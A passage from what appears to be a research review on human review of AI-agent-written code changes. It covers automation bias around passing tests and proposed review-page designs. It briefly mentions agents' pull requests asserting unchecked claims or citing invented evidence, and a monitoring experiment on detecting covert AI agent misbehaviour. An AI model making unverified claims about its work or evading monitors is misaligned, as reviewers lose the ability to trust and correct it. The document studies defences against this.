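Manji had personally decided to approve some of these changes and had left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. Any one of the 71 approvals may mean only that an agent wrote the code, another agent read it, and a script checked that the tests had passed, though the approvals don't prove that no human looked.

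One of the two engineers approved each of the other 192 changes, and Manji's agents wrote nearly all of them. Manji asked the engineers how they review. One of them, E1, leaves reading line by line and running tests to agents and CI. The agents draft a review, and E1 checks whether their findings are valid, reads the text that will appear under E1's name, and decides whether to block the change. When asked about having read and understood every changed line, E1 gave a rating of 3 out of 5 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

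Leaving the test runs to CI is substitution. Leaving the code reading to agents is harder to classify, because agents rather than tests took it over. Whether anything is lost depends on how well the agents read the code. Suppose the coupon shop worked this way and the agent's draft review listed a confusing name and a missing log message. An engineer could confirm both points, get them fixed and approve the change without considering the case of two coupons. Manji acknowledges that someone who validates an agent's findings may share its blind spots.

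E1 had also learned not to rely on a CI pass alone. One agent-written change had passed CI, but when E1's side ran a test five times locally, it failed three times. E1 called the pass "green by luck", and the team fixed the problem before merging. According to E1, the useful reviews compared a claim with real financial data, while the least useful ones only confirmed what CI had already shown. The other engineer, who reads more of the code and checks the tests that agents write, similarly said that review mattered when it involved something outside the change itself, such as trying extreme values.

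Good judgment didn't always affect the outcome. E1 approved two agent-written changes on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that the program would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the main code without the fix.

The passes could also be misleading. On 1 October, before the stricter rule applied, a script that merged the agents' changes logged four of them as passed. Three had failed the required test, and the test hadn't started on the fourth. The script had read a summary of the checks instead of the required test's result.

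This is one very small company, described by the person who ran the process, and only two engineers answered the questions, so we can't assume that other teams work the same way. But the example shows how many different things a green mark and an approval can stand for, which a study of public records would count as identical.

### Stated caution and recorded behaviour

None of these studies isolates the effect of attached test results. Every change in the survey's questions about accepting changes had passed its tests, and so had every change merged under the stricter rule at Bashi AI. Cynthia and colleagues recorded whether checks passed and studied review comments, but they compared groups of developers rather than reviews of passing and failing changes. Dautovi and Wu measured the evidence that came with a change but not how anyone responded to it.

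The studies do allow us to compare what reviewers say with what they do. Most respondents in the survey said they reason through an AI's change before approving it, or need some assurance other than tests. Yet in Peralta and colleagues' sample, about four in five merged changes show no sign that a reviewer asked for anything.

Part of the explanation is that these are different people. To find respondents, Rahman and colleagues invited developers who had posted at least one review comment in projects that use agents, and contributors to large, well-established projects. They also advertised on LinkedIn. People who merge their own agents' work without comment were less likely to be invited, and probably less likely to accept.

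The survey also counts people, while the records count pull requests. If nine developers each carefully review two agent-written changes and a tenth merges 42 unread, 90 percent of the developers are careful, but 70 percent of the changes are merged unread. Something like this may well have happened. The typical peripheral developer in Cynthia and colleagues' data had two agent-authored pull requests, but the average was six because a few people had far more.

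But the differences in sampling probably don't explain everything. Asking people what convinces them, as the survey did, encourages them to describe their standards, and many of Newman and colleagues' respondents admitted that they often fall short of theirs. The records therefore deserve more weight on how much scrutiny agents' changes get, even though they miss reading that leaves no comment. The survey is more useful as evidence that experienced reviewers know a pass isn't enough, which is a reasonable view because many passing patches in benchmark studies turned out to be wrong.

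*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh about their own use of AI. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1 percent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Most developers have presumably also accepted buggy code from a human colleague, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

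In the survey, developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs and showed less automation bias. Careful reading may well be the cause, but the survey can't show how much it helped. Developers who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer of their mistakes, and those who read less closely may have accepted bugs they haven't found yet.

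## Can test results be shown so that they prompt judgment?

Test results can probably be shown in a way that prompts judgment, but the evidence is thin. Of the main proposals, only having reviewers read the tests first appears to have been studied in a controlled experiment with people reviewing code changes. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue in the review of AI-written changes, and such studies would cover most of the other proposals.

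The proposals address two problems. A green mark doesn't show what the tests covered, so a reviewer can't know what she can safely leave to them. The mark may also make her stop looking for bugs, even if she knows the tests have gaps.

### Showing what the tests left out

The simplest way to make gaps visible is to highlight the changed lines that no test ran. For the coupon change this would highlight nothing, since the tests already run every line. A more useful tool would also record the values that the tests put into the new code. The shop's reviewer would then see something like this beside the green mark:

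| What the tests tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of the coupon code run | all |
| Coupons in the basket | 1 in every test |
| Discounts applied | 20%, 100% |
| Lowest final price | 0 euros |

The second row gives her a reason to ask what happens with two coupons. But such a tool would also report many gaps that don't matter, such as the lack of a test with a 37 percent coupon, and she would have to sort through them.

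Extra material takes reviewers time even when they don't have to act on it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes generated from their own comments. Reviews took longer, partly because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes. In a second trial, each fix stayed collapsed unless the reviewer opened it, and reviews took no longer than usual. A collapsed list of untested cases probably wouldn't slow reviews either, but a reviewer who already feels reassured may never open it.

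A display can also reassure people wrongly. Dautovi and Wu's tool labels part of a change "matched" if it finds matching test evidence and "build-only" if it doesn't. Reviewers could use such labels, but the tool's labels agreed with human ones too rarely to be safe on a review page. A wrong "matched" would be another false sign that the code had been tested.

The closest experiment on people used live programming, in which an editor shows the values a program produces, line by line, as someone edits it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, 15 of them students, two small tasks with five AI-written solutions each. Eight people had live values, and the other nine could run the code and print values themselves. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically.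 None of the five solutions did this correctly.

Three of the nine people without live values submitted a wrong solution to this task without noticing. One never ran the code, and the other two tried only one solution and overlooked the tie. Nobody with live values made this mistake, and five of the eight found the problem when they saw that several pairs had the same count. In the other task, three people without live values ran out of time before they could judge the solutions. All six failures were in the group without live values, but with so few people this could be chance (p = 0.206 for each task).

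The text that Ferdowsi and colleagues supplied already contained a tie, so the evidence of the fault was on the screen. The shop's tests contain no basket with two coupons, so their live values would all look fine. If the reviewer entered a 60 percent and a 50 percent coupon for a 40-euro basket, she would see the price fall to 16 euros and then to minus 4. Live values make that experiment easy, but she has to think of it herself. They may also lead people to read less. In the second task, people with live values spent 14 percent of their time in the panel that listed the solutions, compared with 30 percent for the others.

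Research on AI explanations also supports making checks easy. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long review of research and practice, reports that people in the 2023 paper's five experiments engaged more when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. If that holds for code review, a reviewer is more likely to try two coupons when it takes ten seconds than when she first has to install the shop on her own machine.

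### Showing that a test can fail

Cognition runs its benchmark's tests on the old code to remove any that can't fail, and a review page could similarly show whether each new test passes on the old code and on the new code. This is most informative for bug fixes. When the shop corrects the two-coupon fault, the new test should fail on the old code, which charges minus 4 euros, and pass on the corrected code. The comparison is much less informative for the original coupon change, because the code before that change had no coupons.

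Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool introduces small deliberate errors into the new code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they can't detect that error. The reviewer might see this:

| Deliberate error in the coupon code | Tests |
|---|---|
| Apply no discount | fail |
| Accept expired coupons | fail |
| Stop after the first coupon | all pass |

The last row shows that every test would still pass if the code ignored a second coupon. The tool has directed the reviewer to the part of the loop that causes the negative price, though it hasn't found the negative price itself. Most of the extra work is computing, since the server has to rerun the tests for every error, but the reviewer also has to dismiss the errors that make no practical difference.

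*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who relied on a manual version of this. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she ran a system that coding agents had written for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She could not realistically supervise it by reading all the code, and she told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Instead, she deliberately recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks failed.

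Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records. They found several passes that meant less than they seemed to. The backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If the coupon shop expects ten checks, but two never start and the other eight pass, a report like this shows eight out of eight passed. It could also list the two missing checks as "not run", which a reviewer could read in a second.

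The case study has no comparison, so it can't show that recreating failures reduced defects. The operator also helped create the system and its safeguards, which may have made her account too favourable. Her method tests only for failures somebody has already thought of, so automatically generated errors would be more useful to the shop's reviewer, who hasn't thought of the second coupon.

### Reading the tests first

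Reviewers tend to neglect test files. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied whether reading the tests first helps. Ninety-two developers completed 154 reviews of two changes to a small open-source Java project. The researchers made sure that each change contained bugs, such as mishandled corner cases, and maintainability issues, such as misleading names. They randomly assigned each review to show the tests first, the production code (the program itself) first, or only the production code. Developers who had both could switch between them.

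| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability issues found in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Developers who began with the tests found more than twice the share of test bugs but missed more of the maintainability issues in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, while the differences in production bugs and in time could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues accurately summarise the experiment as finding no significant effect on the overall quality or quantity of comments, but their summary leaves out that the new order shifted reviewers' attention without increasing it.

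More attention to tests would be useful in a project that relies on them heavily, but it might still not expose the two-coupon fault. The shop's three tests are correct for the cases they cover, so a reviewer would have to notice that a test is missing, which is different from noticing that one is wrong.

Reading the tests first could make the missing case harder to notice. One developer in Spadini and colleagues' survey preferred to read the production code and "form my own opinion of what should be tested" before looking at the tests. A reviewer who starts with three tests of single coupons may keep thinking about single coupons, while one who starts with the loop in the production code may wonder how often it can run. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because the gap between 28 and 33 percent of production bugs found is too uncertain.

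The order in which reviewers read files would be easy to change. In a talk, Bacchelli (2022) cited a study in which reviewers began with the first file on the page in more than half of reviews. Few reviewers start with tests by choice. Of the 103 developers Spadini and colleagues surveyed, 18 percent always or almost always started with tests, and 40 percent never or almost never did. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked at GitHub pull requests whose reviews did not follow alphabetical order. Among those with both test and production files, reviewers dealt with all the tests first in 29 percent, and most of the other reviews began with production code.

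### Holding the result back

If seeing a passing check makes reviewers stop looking for problems sooner, the review page could hide the result until they have read the change once. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the general idea online with 199 people, though not on code. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three quarters of the time, offered a suggestion and an explanation. Some participants saw these immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, after waiting 30 seconds, or on request.

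When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent of the time for people with one of the other designs. This is how often people picked the right ingredient to remove in those cases:

| Suggestion | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Shown immediately | 8% |
| Held back by one of the three designs | 27% |
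| No AI | 49% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by having a wrong suggestion. The three designs for holding it back did not differ detectably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a forced wait. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well whether they saw the suggestion immediately or later. They also found the three designs more complex to use than seeing the suggestion immediately.

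A wrong suggestion points people to a wrong answer, while a green mark gives them no reason to look further, so prompting judgment could help more or less in code review than it does when a machine makes suggestions. Studies of mammogram readers conflict on whether it helps to read the mammogram before seeing the machine's output.

The bigger difficulty is that a reviewer can often work out the result. Many teams don't start a review until the checks have passed, so a reviewer knows that any change she receives has passed, even if the page hides the mark. To keep her from knowing, the team would have to send her failing changes too. If 180 of the shop's 1,000 changes fail and a full reading takes half an hour, reviewers would spend 90 hours reading changes that the server could have sent back automatically.

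The page could instead hide the details of the tests at first. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test result. The shop's reviewer would know that the change had passed, but she would have to write down what might go wrong, such as a price below zero, before the page showed her the three tests. She could then see that none of them covers her case. The developer in Spadini and colleagues' survey already does something similar, but this approach conflicts with reading the tests first.

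A milder option is to give people only part of an explanation, so they must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. A review page could similarly list the cases the tests cover and leave the reviewer to think of the missing ones.

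### Asking for a reason at approval

A reviewer can currently approve a change with one click. Requiring her to give a reason is meant to make her recall what she checked and hold her accountable for it. Whether it does depends largely on the question. Jarmak points out that anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, and recommends questions that call for specific evidence. For the coupon change, the page could require the reviewer to state which input is most likely to produce a wrong price and how she knows that it doesn't.

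*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people. Participants judged five AI-written texts, each shown with the plan the AI had followed, and three of the plans contained a planted error. One group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

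People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the people who got the plain button. In the paper's regression, however, people who identified assumptions had lower odds of judging correctly than the control group. The regression also reverses the paper's finding about which tasks were harder, so its outcome may be coded backwards.

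Participants nevertheless considered the what-if question more helpful, so a team that chose its approval question by asking reviewers which one they liked might choose the wrong one. For the coupon change, an assumption question might be "What does this code take for granted about the basket?" A good answer is that the basket contains one coupon.

A written reason also has no effect unless the tool acts on it, as the two conditional approvals at Bashi AI showed. Where agents already draft reviews, an agent can write the reason too, which would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

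### Separating claims from confirmed results

An agent's pull request can mix test results with unchecked claims. Suppose the coupon change arrives with the description "All tests pass. Handles multiple coupons." The server can confirm that the tests pass, but nobody has checked that the change handles multiple coupons. *Plausible Is Not Enough* recommends that tools distinguish what an agent claims from what a person has validated, and show what remains uncertain. The pull request page could list "Handles multiple coupons" under the agent's claims, with a blank field for who confirmed it and how.

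This targets two of the mechanisms behind automation bias. It stops reviewers from treating the green mark as evidence for claims the server never tested, and it makes it harder for each person to assume that someone else has looked. The drawback is that someone has to confirm those claims and update the record each time the agent pushes a new version.

Part of the sorting could be automatic. Dautovi and Wu's tool uses a language model to check whether a pull request contains certain evidence, and applies the label "unverified" if the model cites files that aren't there. This catches invented evidence, but not a real test that is unrelated to the claim.

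The experiments so far have tested simpler labels. Butler and colleagues tested a note about AI use that had no icon or badge and didn't identify a claim to check. It had no detectable effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes a different result from Tang and colleagues' laboratory study of 28 students. Students who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. However, they were repairing the code, so they had to engage with it anyway.

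The same paper describes a more elaborate design by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who worked with 17 practitioners to develop a layered, risk-based way of reviewing large AI-written changes. They then surveyed 43 people. A survey can show whether people like the design, but not whether they find more faults when using it.

### The case against more friction

Suppose a company merges 3,000 changes a month and requires reviewers to give a reason for approving each one. At two minutes per reason, that takes 100 hours a month, mostly on spelling corrections and routine updates. Reviewers would soon start pasting a stock sentence. Their approvals would be as perfunctory as before but would look more careful to an auditor. Jarmak also warns of this, and adds that people may move their approvals to a channel nobody can observe.

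This objection is strong because the experiments were short. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and those in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment judged five texts in an hour. Neither experiment can show how people respond to the thousandth prompt. In the flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside every recommendation did not help even within a single session.

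This problem is much smaller for proposals that only add information, such as a "not run" label or a list of deliberate errors that the tests missed, because nobody has to type anything. People can learn to ignore this information too, but doing so takes no time and doesn't create a false record of careful review.

Prompts that interrupt people could be limited to risky changes. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching covert misbehaviour by AI agents. In it, sending only flagged cases to a person, rather than every case, raised the detection rate by about 15 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It is unknown whether this result carries over to ordinary code review.

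Targeting also brings back the original problem. If the page shows a question only on changes that a rule marks as risky, reviewers will learn to treat the lack of a question as an all-clear and read the other changes less carefully. The choice of rule therefore matters. A rule based on size could miss the coupon loop, which may be only a dozen lines long, while a rule covering any code that calculates a price would catch it.
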